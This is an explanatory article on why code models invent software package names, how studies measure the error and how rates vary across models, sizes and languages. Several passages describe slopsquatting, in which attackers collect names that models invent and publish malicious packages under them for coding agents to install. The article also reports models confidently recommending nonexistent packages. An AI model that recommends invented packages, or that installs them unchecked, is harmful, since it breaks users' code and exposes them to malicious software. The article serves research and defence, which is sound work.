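# Why code models invent software packages, and what training frequency predicts

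## Packages, registries and how a code model names them

A package hallucination is a language model's reference to a software package that did not exist when the model generated the text. The name may appear in code, an installation command or a plain recommendation, and it usually looks as plausible as the real names around it. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of the error, and it tested 16 models that wrote Python and JavaScript. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) found that five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, each hallucinated between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of their package references.

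### What an install command does

Most programmers use ready-made code for tasks such as reading spreadsheets, drawing charts and connecting to databases. A package is a unit of reusable code that a programmer installs by name from a registry, the public catalogue for a given language. Python has PyPI, JavaScript has npm, Rust has crates.io and Ruby has RubyGems. Churilov counts about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads.

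To install a package, a programmer types a command such as `pip install numpy` for Python, or `npm install` followed by a package name for JavaScript. The installer looks the name up in the registry. If the name is there, it downloads the package and any other packages it depends on. If the name is missing, the command fails with an error. The installer selects the package by name alone, so it can't detect when the programmer meant a different one. Installation can also run code from the package, so a malicious package can do damage before the programmer's own program uses it.

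A Python package can have one name for installing it and another for using it in code. Python code loads a module with an `import` line, and the name in that line is the import name. For numpy the two names are the same. For the machine-learning library scikit-learn they differ, so a programmer types `pip install scikit-learn` but writes `import sklearn`. The image library Pillow is imported as `PIL` because it began as an offshoot of an older library of that name and kept the import name so that existing users could switch easily. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains that matching names are only a convention, which PyPI does not enforce. It warns against installing whatever name follows the word `import`, since the package under that name may be a different one, and possibly malicious.

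JavaScript is simpler because a `require` line, which loads code, normally gives the package's own name, so a wrong name in the code is also wrong for the installer. JavaScript package names can also include a scope, a prefix that starts with @ and groups the packages of one user or organisation. According to npm's documentation, only the owner of a scope can add packages to it.

Whether a name is invented therefore depends on the registry and the date. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a name as invented if it is absent from npm, PyPI or crates.io. It also separates "induced" hallucinations, where the prompt includes a request for a nonexistent package, from "natural" ones, where the model produces the name unasked. A name can also exist in the wrong registry. If a model recommends an npm package for a Python program and PyPI has no package by that name, the reference still fails. *PackMonitor*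 (2026) explicitly includes such cases in its definition.

### From prompt to install line

In one of Churilov's examples of a wrong package name, the prompt asked for JavaScript code to set up an observability kit (software that records what a running program is doing) that exports traces and metrics and logs errors. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered with code that loads a component called `NodeSDK` from the package `@opentelemetry/auto`. OpenTelemetry is a real open-source project with 170 packages in its npm scope, but `@opentelemetry/auto` is not one of them. `NodeSDK` comes from `@opentelemetry/sdk-node`, as shown in the setup guide from OpenSearch, an open-source search and analytics project. On the next line, the model loaded something else from `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which does exist. OpenTelemetry describes that package as a bundle for gathering data from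 popular libraries without changing the program's code.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A package name usually takes several tokens. Models differ in how they split names, but `@opentelemetry/auto` might become `@`, `open`, `telemetry`, `/` and `auto`. The model uses the prompt and the text it has written so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule picks one, the software adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. The model therefore generates a package name token by token rather than choosing it whole from a list.

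The probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large amount of text. For code models, this text includes public source code, programming forums and documentation. This text contains many package names, but the finished model has no copy of the registry in which to look them up.

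Some made-up numbers show where the name can go wrong. Suppose that after `require('@opentelemetry/` the model gives the token `sdk` a probability of 0.6 and `auto` a probability of 0.3, and that the decoding rule happens to pick `auto`. The correct package is now out of reach, because nothing that follows can turn `auto` into `sdk-node`. Suppose next that a hyphen has a probability of 0.6 and a closing quotation mark 0.4. The hyphen leads on towards `auto-instrumentations-node`, a package that exists but is the wrong one for this component. The quotation mark ends the name, and the name is an invention. The probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of the ones before it:

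P(name | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Once the scope is written, the invented name in this toy case has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The text written so far could still have become a real name at every step until the closing quotation mark.

In an interview for *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* in Communications of the ACM, Joseph Spracklen described a worse version of the same problem. Only finitely many packages exist, so a model can start a name with tokens that no valid name begins with, and it then has to finish the name anyway.

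Random sampling explains only some invented package names. Most systems pick tokens with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. In the 2024 tests, Spracklen and colleagues looked closely at four models, and all four invented more names as the temperature rose, with a steep increase at the top of the range. But removing low-probability tokens before each pick, which should help if invented names come from unlikely picks, slightly raised the rate. Many of the same inventions also came back when the team repeated a prompt. Spracklen and colleagues concluded that a decoder that always takes the most probable token would still produce packages that do not exist, which means that the model rates the wrong token highest for at least some invented names.

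When the user runs the code, JavaScript reports that it cannot find the module, and the obvious fix is to run `npm install @opentelemetry/auto`. This is the first step that consults the registry. Models also write install commands themselves, token by token in the same way, though only about 7 percent of the output in the 2024 study contained one. Without tools, a model's choice of package name depends only on its own probabilities. A coding agent, meaning a model that can run commands as well as write text, may search npm first or read the installer's error and try again.

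### How often, and how sure

If the probabilities come from text, they should depend on how often the text contained the right answer. Training frequency is how often a name, or a name used for a given purpose, occurs in a model's pretraining text. These two frequencies can differ. Every mention of `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node` also contains the characters `@opentelemetry/auto`, so that string may be common in the pretraining text even though no package has that name. To answer the prompt, the model instead needed to know that `NodeSDK` is in `sdk-node`.

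A few packages, like numpy, appear constantly in Python code. Very many others, known as the long tail, each appear rarely, and some appear almost nowhere outside their own documentation. A package that appeared after the model's developers collected their training text has a training frequency of zero, however popular it has become since.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated or implied probability of being right and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model puts 70 percent confidence on each of a hundred package names, about seventy of them exist. A token's probability is a forecast of what text comes next, so it only indirectly estimates whether a package exists. A model can give a high probability to a name that doesn't exist, or a low probability to a real one because four other real packages would do the job equally well.

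### Invented packages among other coding errors

Most of the ways models get code wrong have nothing to do with packages. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, examined 3,120 code samples by hand and classed 1,212 passages as hallucinations. They counted only code that directly conflicts with something established, which excludes plain syntax errors and reasoning mistakes. Of these passages, 39.6 percent conflicted with the request and 25.5 percent with other parts of the same code, for instance by using a variable that the code never defines. The remaining 34.9 percent conflicted with outside knowledge, mostly knowledge of libraries or the project (26.0 percent of all the hallucinations).

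Invented packages belong to that last group, along with calls to functions that a real package does not offer and calls with the wrong arguments. But the 26 percent does not indicate how common invented packages are, because it comes from two benchmarks that asked models to write single functions, many of them inside existing projects whose developers had already chosen the packages.

An invented package also differs from those related errors because a stranger can usually publish a package under the invented name on PyPI within minutes. If a model calls a function that numpy lacks, the program stops with an error, and only numpy's maintainers could add the function.

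At best, an invented name breaks the code, and Michael Pradel, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Communications of the ACM that fixing hallucinated code can take a developer longer than writing it by hand. At worst, it enables slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers a name that models invent so that people or agents install the package. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, describes how an attacker can give a model common coding tasks, collect the package names that do not exist, publish malicious packages under them, and wait. This would not work with `@opentelemetry/auto`, because no outsider can publish in that scope. In an early demonstration, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package as `huggingface-cli`, a name that models had repeatedly invented, and it received 30,000 downloads in three months, as Willison reported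 in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. When a coding agent installs a package, perhaps no human reads the name, and the attacker's code runs wherever the agent runs. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, extended the risk to code repositories, where models supplied invented names in up to 85 percent of requests to copy one.

### Three explanations

A model that can write telemetry code may still get the name of the package wrong, perhaps because the right name occurred too rarely in pretraining for the model to reproduce it. If so, training frequency should predict which requests produce wrong names, and putting the right names into the prompt should fix much of the problem.

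Alternatively, the model may have applied a learned naming pattern too widely. OpenTelemetry's packages are all named with a scope, a slash and a short description, and nothing in that form rules out `auto`. Churilov suggests overextended naming conventions as one reason models from different companies invent the same package names. Another suggested reason is that tutorials often call a package by an informal name, which then appears in every company's training text. If models do overextend naming patterns, they could get names wrong even in a family of packages they have seen often.

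Pradel points out that developers rarely train models to say they do not know, and a `require` line has no conventional way to leave the name blank. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) write in *Package Hallucinations* that a model inventing a name in a confident tone "provides no cues for doubt". If models invent names because they have not learned to express doubt, their internal workings might well carry some sign of uncertainty that their answers leave out.

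*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) argues that ignorance does not fully explain invented packages. In its example, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered a single Python request with a mixture of real and invented packages. The paper concludes that the model had package knowledge but could not reliably distinguish valid names from plausible fakes. This is suggestive, but a model could know many packages and still not know the one it needed. The Haiku answer, which lists a real OpenTelemetry package and an invented one on consecutive lines, is also consistent with both explanations. These examples leave open whether an invented name comes from a gap in memory, a wrong generalisation, or a failure to admit doubt.

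## How researchers count invented packages

To choose between these explanations, researchers need to count invented names, and the counts depend on their method. They have to extract the package names from each response, choose the numerator and denominator of the rate, and decide which list of existing packages to use and from what date.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that results can depend heavily on the software that reads the package names. Their tool has Llama-3.1-8B write Python code, checks the package names in it, and makes the model try again if any look invented. In an early version, the model ran out of retries on 79 percent of prompts. That figure fell to 57 percent after they repaired the code that picks out names, and to 30 percent after they added a table of import names. These repairs did not change the model itself. The prompts overlapped between versions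 but were not identical, and the last version also fixed an unrelated software mismatch, so the exact size of each drop means little.

### Getting the names out

The obvious method is to collect the `import` lines from Python code and the `require` lines from JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues rejected it, because those lines name modules, and different packages can contain modules of the same name. The code alone doesn't settle which package it needs. They got their package names in three other ways:

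- They searched the responses for `pip install` and `npm install` commands. They had not asked for these, which is why only about 7 percent of the output contained one.
- They gave each piece of code back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages the code required. A programmer might do the same after an error about a missing package.
- They gave the model the original request again, without any code, and asked which packages would be useful for solving it.

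About 97 percent of the 2.23 million package references came from answers to the two questions, and the rest came from install commands, according to the counts in the study's appendix.

These questions push a model towards naming packages more than ordinary code writing does. A model writing code can rely on the language's built-in features and name no package, and the team's instructions allowed it to reply "None" if a request needed no code. When the team asked about finished code, the model could reply "None" only if there was no code to look at. When they asked about the task, it had to begin its response with a package name. Half the requests were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and the team had not removed the ones that needed no code, so a model had to recommend packages for some problems that might not need any. The team also used a temperature of 0.01 for the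 package questions, against 0.7 for code, which worked in the opposite direction because models invent fewer names at low temperatures.

It is hard to tell how much the questions changed the rates. CodeLlama 7B, a small open model, invented 16 percent of the Python packages in its install commands but 26 percent of its Python packages overall. DeepSeek's smallest model invented 27 percent in install commands but 14 percent overall. Models write install commands for some requests and not others, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

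Churilov asked no follow-up questions and took package names directly from the install commands and import statements in the responses. This is closer to what a programmer receives, but it yields far fewer names. His totals imply about 0.8 package references per response for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with about 3.4 per request for GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 study. Churilov compares his rates directly with the 2024 ones because both divide invented references by all references. But the two studies collected references differently, and the lowest 2024 rate, 3.59 percent, covers only Python, while Haiku's 3.63 percent covers both languages. The similarity of these two rates is therefore weak evidence that models have not improved.

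Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) ran the main tests in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* on eight small open models, which wrote no code and only listed packages that would help with a task.

Extracting package names from code also introduces errors. An early version of Raj and Sahu's tool mistook the abbreviation `np` in `import numpy as np` for a package, and picked up words such as "github" from English sentences. When a participant in their user study typed a list of three packages, the tool treated "and" as a fourth. In Churilov's data, a third of the npm names that earlier versions had listed as possible inventions (383 of 1,146) were other text, such as file-path shortcuts and template placeholders. His method also misses some real references because it reads only the first package after `pip install` and ignores requirements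 files and alternative installers such as uv and yarn.

### Three rates from the same responses

Suppose a model answers n prompts. Its response to prompt i contains gᵢ package references, of which hᵢ are invented. Researchers then use three different rates:

Mention-level rate = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Per-prompt average = (h₁/g₁ + h₂/g₂ + … + hₙ/gₙ) / n

Generation-level rate = (number of responses with at least one invented package) / n

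Djire and colleagues call the mention-level rate "micro" and the per-prompt average "macro". They count a response with no packages as zero in the macro average.

The rates can disagree about which model is worse. Here are two imaginary models that each answer five prompts and name 20 packages:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses without inventions | 4, each with 2 packages | 2, each with 4 packages |
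| Responses with inventions | 1, with 12 packages, 6 of them invented | 3, each with 4 packages, 1 of them invented |
| Mention-level rate | 6/20 = 30% | 3/20 = 15% |
| Per-prompt average | (6/12)/5 = 10% | (3 × 1/4)/5 = 15% |
| Generation-level rate | 1/5 = 20% | 3/5 = 60% |

Model A invents twice as many names, but they all appear in one long answer. A user of model B is three times as likely to see an invented package in any given response. An attacker collecting names to register might care about the mention-level rate, while the generation-level rate is more useful to a programmer who asks one question at a time.

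The ranking of real models can also depend on which measure is used. In tests by Djire and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B had a mention-level rate of 39.2 percent across four languages, compared with 29.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. By the per-prompt average, Llama was worse, with 26.5 percent compared with DeepSeek's 21.9 percent. The DeepSeek model named about one package per prompt, so it must have named none for some prompts, and each of those added a zero to its average.

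Refusals have a similar effect. Suppose model B receives five more prompts and declines them all. Its mention-level rate stays at 15 percent because refusals mention no packages, real or invented. Its generation-level rate falls from 60 to 30 percent, even though the model is less useful and no more accurate.

Churilov's study counted any response without usable code as a refusal, including an empty response or the word "none". By that definition, GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.51 percent of prompts. Of the five models, it had the highest mention-level rate (5.02 percent) and the lowest generation-level rate (2.15 percent). Dividing by answered prompts alone would raise its generation-level rate to about 3.1 percent, in the middle of the group. That adjustment assumes that the prompts it answered were like the ones it refused, and Churilov points out that they may not have been. He ran the model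 at its minimal reasoning setting to save money and did not test whether a higher setting would reduce refusals.

Differences in units also make studies hard to compare. Spracklen and colleagues contrast their 5.76 percent for GPT-3.5 with 24.2 percent in earlier work by Bar Lanyado. Lanyado writes in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that in his first test, GPT-3.5 recommended at least one invented package for almost 30 percent of 457 questions. If he also counted by question in his later test, that explains part of the gap, since an answer with several packages has several chances to include an invented one.

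Averages across models also depend on how the results are weighted. The 2024 study's overall figure of 19.7 percent pools all package references, so models that list more packages have more influence on it. Its better-known figures, 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones, match plain averages that give equal weight to each test of a model in one programming language.

### Real names that are missing from the registry

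Python comes with a large standard library of modules that need no installation, such as `os` for working with files and `json` for reading a common data format. These modules are not packages on PyPI, so a researcher who checks names only against PyPI will count them as invented.

To measure the error from omitting standard-library modules, Djire and colleagues scored the same answers with and without a list of them. With default settings, leaving out the list raised the average rate of invented packages in Python from 24.7 to 32.3 percent. The largest error was 9.4 percentage points, in a test where the models criticised and revised their own answers. In Ruby, the error never exceeded 2.5 points.

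The error can also distort comparisons between remedies. With the list, self-revision did about as well as always choosing the most probable token (19.0 against 19.3 percent). Without it, self-revision looked a point worse. Both gaps are small enough to be noise, but the error would unfairly penalize a remedy that leads models to name more standard modules.

Djire and colleagues found that Python rates were overstated by up to 9.4 points in tests with their own models and prompts. They conclude that earlier work overstated rates by up to that much, but they did not rescore anyone else's data, so their evidence doesn't quite show that. The size of the error depends on the method. Churilov checked the supposed inventions from his earlier versions against lists of built-in modules for Python and JavaScript and found no matches.

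Import names such as `PIL`, which belongs to Pillow, caused him far more trouble, because a script that looks them up on PyPI may find nothing, or a different package. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) found an extreme case in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*. They collected 1,134 Python programs from six models, using tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark built around well-known libraries. After they matched import names to packages, every apparent invention turned out to be the import name of a real package, such as the image library OpenCV. The result is little guide to requests for obscure libraries, but it shows that without this matching, every import counted as invented can be correct.

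A table of import names doesn't help if the tool checks it too late. Raj and Sahu's tool checks its table only when PyPI has no package under the name. PyPI has a package called `pil`, so the tool skipped the table and judged that package by its sparse registry details. It flagged `pil` 36 times, a fifth of all its flags. Raj and Sahu say that half of their flags are names that already exist on PyPI and are poor lookalikes of real projects, but at least some of these were probably correct import lines.

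If a Python name appears only in import lines, Churilov looks it up in a public table of about 1,157 import names and doesn't count it as invented if the table links it to a package that exists. If the name appears even once in an install command, he doesn't make this exception, because the installer will fetch whatever package has exactly that name. Import names too rare to be in the table still count as invented, which probably still makes his Python rates a little too high.

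### When the list was made

A saved list of packages goes out of date because registries grow every day. The developers of garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for weaknesses, warn about this in its documentation. If the list is older than the model's training data, the tool will flag real packages that are in the training data but not on the list. If the list is newer, the tool can miss inventions, because somebody may have since published a package under the invented name. By default, garak uses lists from October 2024 for PyPI, npm and RubyGems, and from March 2025 for crates.io, so it flags any package published after those dates as invented.

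Spracklen and colleagues used lists from 10 January 2024. They argue that their rates are a lower bound, because some names on the lists might be inventions that an attacker had already registered. Such names would lower the measured rates, but the standard-library and import-name errors raise them, so it is unclear whether the rates are too high or too low overall.

In his first three versions, Churilov checked responses from April 2026 against lists published with the 2024 study's data. For version 4, in November 2026, he looked up every remaining name in the live registries. A busy server may reject a request for reasons unrelated to the package, so he used two separate lookup services for each registry and ran the whole check twice, at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as absent only if both services returned "not found" in both rounds. If the results differed or included another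 error, he marked the name as unknown and left it out of the count.

Churilov ran the check more than six months after the models wrote their responses, so he also had to work out which packages had existed at the time of the responses. For each package he found, he compared its creation date with the date of the response, using the recorded creation time on npm and the earliest file upload on PyPI. If the package was newer than the response, the model had invented the name and somebody had registered it later.

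Of the 2,464 names he checked, 161 belonged to packages that existed before the model named them, and the old lists had wrongly counted these as inventions. Another 25 were inventions that somebody registered afterwards, and a simple lookup in November would have counted these as real. A real package could still look like an invention if its owner deleted it from PyPI between April and November.

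Churilov and garak's developers would classify some names differently. Suppose a model finishes training in 2024, a new package appears in 2025, and the model produces its name in a 2026 test. Churilov would count the name as valid because the package existed when the model wrote it. Garak's developers would call it a hallucination that their tool missed, because the model could not have known of the package. Churilov's rule better predicts what happens when a user runs the install command, but the developers' view is more useful for studying training frequency because the model got the name right only by luck.

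### What Churilov's corrections changed

Version 4 lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 1,394 invented references to 1,098, and import names made up 189 of the 296 that Churilov removed. He gives the same breakdown for all five models:

| Invented references | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions 1–3 | 1,394 | 1,866 | 1,974 | 1,531 | 1,190 |
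| Import name of a real package | −189 | −202 | −207 | −164 | −144 |
| Package already existed | −51 | −63 | −77 | −63 | −45 |
| Name the registry would reject | −44 | −169 | −49 | −36 | −7 |
| Status unknown | −11 | −23 | −14 | −15 | −12 |
| Spelling variant or other | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Version 4 | 1,098 | 1,407 | 1,625 | 1,251 | 982 |

A registry would reject some names, such as those with spaces or line breaks, so they can't be packages and an attacker can't register them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 169 such references and GPT-5.4-mini only 7, so the old method penalized some models more than others. After the corrections, seven of the ten pairwise differences between models were statistically significant, up from five.

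Churilov wrote down his definitions and main test before he contacted the registries, and he logged 20 later changes to the plan. He added the import-name rule, which had the largest effect, before the first live check, so he did not choose it after seeing the new results. He kept the plan in a private repository, so nobody else can confirm when he made these decisions.

The earlier versions reported that 4.62 to 6.10 percent of package references were invented and that all five models shared 127 invented names. The corrected figures are 3.63 to 5.02 percent and 104 names. Of the names on the old shared list, 26 came only from correct import statements. Churilov also could not reproduce the 127 from his stored data, which gave 139 under the old method.

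The old numbers still circulate, partly because Churilov presented the work before he corrected it. In the abstract for a conference talk on 6 October, Churilov (2026) gave 0.343 as the overlap between the names that DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini invent, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The correction barely changed that figure, to 0.342, but it changed the rates and the list of shared names much more. Articles that give rates of 4.62 to 6.10 percent or a count of 127 shared names are using results that Churilov has withdrawn.

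## Rates across models, sizes and programming languages

In the main measurement studies, rates of invented packages on ordinary prompts with standard settings range from 0.2 to 63 percent. In one test, 0.2 percent of the JavaScript responses from Nemotron, a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted in training, whose count is the usual measure of model size), contained an invented package. In another, 63 percent of the Rust packages that Qwen 1.5B recommended did not exist. The tests differed in model, language, prompts and unit of measurement, so this gap alone doesn't show which of these matters.

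### Models from 2023 and 2024

Spracklen and colleagues chose prompts to cover most of what programmers ask for. Half came from Stack Overflow, where they took the 20 highest-voted questions under each of 240 topic tags, once for 2023 and once for all earlier years. For the other half, they collected the official descriptions of the most downloaded packages and had Llama-2 70B, an open model, turn each description into a coding task. Fourteen models wrote code in both Python and JavaScript, and two specialised Python models wrote only Python. This made 30 tests of 19,200 code samples each, a total of 576,000.

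Of the 2.23 million package references in the study, 440,445 (19.7 percent) named packages that were not in the registry. This rate averaged 5.2 percent for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7 percent for the open models. It ranged from 3.59 percent in Python and 4.00 percent in JavaScript for GPT-4 Turbo to 26.1 and 35.7 percent for CodeLlama 7B. No open model had a rate below 13.6 percent in either language.

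*Importing Phantoms* followed in January 2025, testing 11 models and adding Rust. Its prompts combined seven ways of asking with 13 tasks, and each model answered all 91 combinations five times per language. The study measures the share of responses that contain an invented package. For GPT-4o, this was 1.76 percent in JavaScript, 3.52 percent in Python and 10.99 percent in Rust. The averages across all 11 models were 14.7 percent in JavaScript, 23.1 percent in Python and 24.7 percent in Rust.

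Those averages are high partly because the prompts were hard. One prompt format asked for five example libraries for a task, and one task was to draw a schematic on a Tektronix 4051, a desktop computer from the 1970s. A model asked to name five Rust libraries for that machine can do little except decline or invent names. With only 13 tasks, a single task can also move a model's rate by up to 7.7 percentage points. The results are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a working programmer will encounter an invented name.

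### Rust, small models and the 2026 frontier

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) tested only Rust, whose packages are called crates. They had three commercial models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus) and three open models write code for 1,001 questions from Stack Overflow, 793 documented functions from GitHub projects and 1,000 tasks that a model wrote from crate descriptions. Of the 48,494 crate references, 22.23 percent matched no known crate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.18 percent, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, 26.90 percent.

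About 45 percent of these references are the names of real modules, mostly from Rust's standard library, that the code used as if they were separate crates. For instance, a program might call `HashMap::new` without importing HashMap from `std::collections`. The program won't compile, but one extra line fixes it and there is no package to install. If these references counted as valid, the overall rate would be about 12 percent. Some of the rest may come from the extraction software. Five of the ten most frequent invented names are standard Rust types with the same stray letter in front, which looks like the remains of a tab character.

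A third of the names that are not misplaced modules lack a hyphen that the nearest real crate name contains. Zheng and colleagues also point out that naming a crate in Rust code doesn't download it. The programmer has to list it in a separate file, `Cargo.toml`, so the reported rate measures broken code more directly than exposure to attackers.

Djire and colleagues asked models for package lists instead of code. They started from the 1,000 most popular packages in each of four languages, had GPT-4o-mini write a task from each package's description, and ran every test three times. Across the four languages, the share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 16.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 47.9 percent for Qwen 1.5B. With the eight models weighted equally, this share averaged 22.2 percent in Python, 23.4 percent in JavaScript, 35.1 percent in Ruby and 38.2 percent in Rust. The study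 appeared in August 2026, but its models are small and mostly date from 2023 and 2024, so it provides little evidence about the best models of 2026.

The main source for newer models is Churilov, who gave the 2024 prompts to five of them and collected one response per prompt, 199,840 in all. The mention-level rates were 3.63 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.80 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 5.02 for GPT-5.4-mini. The differences among the last three could be due to chance. Generation-level rates ranged from 2.15 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, which refused many prompts, to 3.39 percent for Gemini.

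Reusing the old prompts made the comparison with 2024 cleaner, but those prompts have been public since January 2025 and may be in the newer models' training data. That would make the rates look better than they would on fresh prompts. It is also unclear which DeepSeek model answered. The company's service offered V3.2 under a general label, but some of its responses in the same period carried a V4 model's identifier.

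The last two columns of this table use different units, so figures cannot be compared across them. Each range runs from the best model to the worst.

| Study | Models | Share of package references that are invented | Share of responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 16, from 2023–24 | Python 3.6–26.1%; JavaScript 4.0–35.7% | – |
| *Importing Phantoms* | 11, mostly from 2024 | – | JavaScript 0.2–24.6%; Python 2.4–46.2%; Rust 0.2–43.1% |
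| Zheng and colleagues | 3 commercial, 3 open | Rust 16.2–26.9% | – |
| Djire and colleagues | 8 open, 1–8 billion parameters | Four languages together 16.1–47.9% | – |
| Churilov | 5, named above | Python and JavaScript together 3.6–5.0% | Python and JavaScript together 2.2–3.4% |

### Open and commercial models

In 2024, the share of packages that were invented was about four times as high for open models as for commercial ones. In Churilov's data, the rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, falls in the middle of the commercial models' rates. In the Rust study, the open models had a slightly lower rate than the commercial ones (20.8 against 23.3 percent).

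DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, while none of the open models in the 2024 study had more than about 47 billion, so its result doesn't show that open models in general have caught up. The 2024 gap may have been due as much to size and training budget as to whether the weights were public. The small open models tested by Djire and colleagues still invented between a sixth and a half of their packages. Churilov limits his claim to frontier models and says that smaller models still in use may have rates like those of 2024.

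He suggests three reasons why the range has shrunk: open models have closed the gap at the top, developers may have little left to gain from cleaning up package references in training data, and companies now finish their models in similar ways. He tested none of these, and the first is more a description of the result than a cause of it.

His evidence for the second reason is that the best rate of 2026, 3.63 percent, nearly equals the best of 2024, 3.59 percent, but the 2024 figure covers only Python. GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 3.59 percent in Python and 4.00 in JavaScript, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had 4.38 and 2.04. On these numbers, the best Python rate rose slightly and the best JavaScript rate fell by about half. The two studies collected package names differently, so neither change is certain, but the figures are not evidence that progress has stopped at 3.6 percent.

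### Larger models

A larger model can store more facts, so it should know more package names. The measurements only partly agree.

In *Importing Phantoms*, larger models tended to invent packages at a lower rate. The correlation between size and rate was −0.54, where −1 would be a perfect linear decrease and 0 would be no linear relation. The reported p-value, about 0.001, is consistent with a calculation on 33 data points, one for each model in each language. That treats the three results from each model as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The calculation also uses an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

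Llama 3.1 8B averaged 15.2 percent across the three languages, better than the 22.8 percent of the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The study also included two models made by training Llama 3.1 70B further. Abacus.AI's Dracarys averaged 12.8 percent, and NVIDIA's Nemotron averaged 1.8 percent. The highest and lowest rates among these three 70B models therefore differed by a factor of about 13, even though the models had the same pretraining. Later training seems to matter a great deal, though a model can also get a lower generation-level rate by naming fewer packages.

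The rates correlated more strongly with coding skill than with model size. Their correlation with scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, was −0.79 across the ten models with scores. *Importing Phantoms* recommends such scores as a quick guide to which models invent packages. But the correlation was only −0.29 on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, which weakens the case for relying on either benchmark.

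At first sight, Djire and colleagues found a large benefit from size. Moving from the smaller to the larger model of the same family cut the mention-level rate by about half:

- DeepSeek-Coder, from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters: 39.2 to 20.9 percent
- Gemma 3, from 1 to 4 billion: 38.2 to 18.4 percent
- Qwen 2.5, from 1.5 to 3 billion: 47.9 to 27.6 percent

The per-prompt averages fell much less than the mention-level rates, from 21.9 to 20.2 percent for DeepSeek, 24.2 to 18.1 for Gemma and 30.0 to 23.9 for Qwen. Small models sometimes produce very long lists full of invented packages, which dominate the mention-level rate. DeepSeek's small model also often named no package at all, which lowered its average. A user who asks for a recommendation would probably notice some improvement with the larger models, but less than the drop in the mention-level rate.

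The results for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B show how fragile these comparisons are. In the 2024 study it had the lowest Python rate of any open model, 13.6 percent, while the 6.7B and 33B versions had slightly higher rates of about 16.5 percent. In JavaScript, rates fell with size, from 27.5 to 24.1 to 17.1 percent. When Djire and colleagues tested the 1.3B model in Python, its rate was 35.6 percent. Random sampling does not explain the difference, because the rate rose to 44.3 percent when they always took the most probable token. CodeLlama had no consistent trend with size in the 2024 study either, as the 13B version had lower rates than both the 7B and 34B versions in both languages.

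In Rust, Zheng and colleagues found no effect of size. They tested six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all had rates between 18.8 and 21.6 percent. The larger DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly worse than the smaller one. The team suggests that training data may contain too little Rust for extra parameters to help, but did not test this. Or their measure may not be very sensitive to what a larger model learns. If nearly half of the errors are misplaced standard-library modules, a model could name many more crates correctly and still get a similar score. This could also explain why the study found that temperature made no difference.

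The type of task matters too. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B had a rate of 21.6 percent when it wrote Rust code for Zheng and colleagues. Its general-purpose relative of the same size had a rate of 63.1 percent when Djire and colleagues asked it to list Rust packages (crates), and it named nearly 11 per prompt. A program needs only a few crates, while a long list uses up the names a small model knows. Zheng and colleagues also counted the standard library as a valid crate.

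Size helps even less when the user supplies the false name. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models requests that no correct program could satisfy, many of which named a package that does not exist. These are induced hallucinations, so the rates don't measure how often models invent names unprompted. For nonexistent packages and software features, models with up to 7 billion parameters went along with 88 percent of requests, and models with at least 80 billion went along with 61 percent. For nonexistent npm packages and Rust crates, the figures were 100 and 85 percent. In the closest comparison, the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which share a training recipe, went along with 79 and 80 percent of requests involving nonexistent packages and features.

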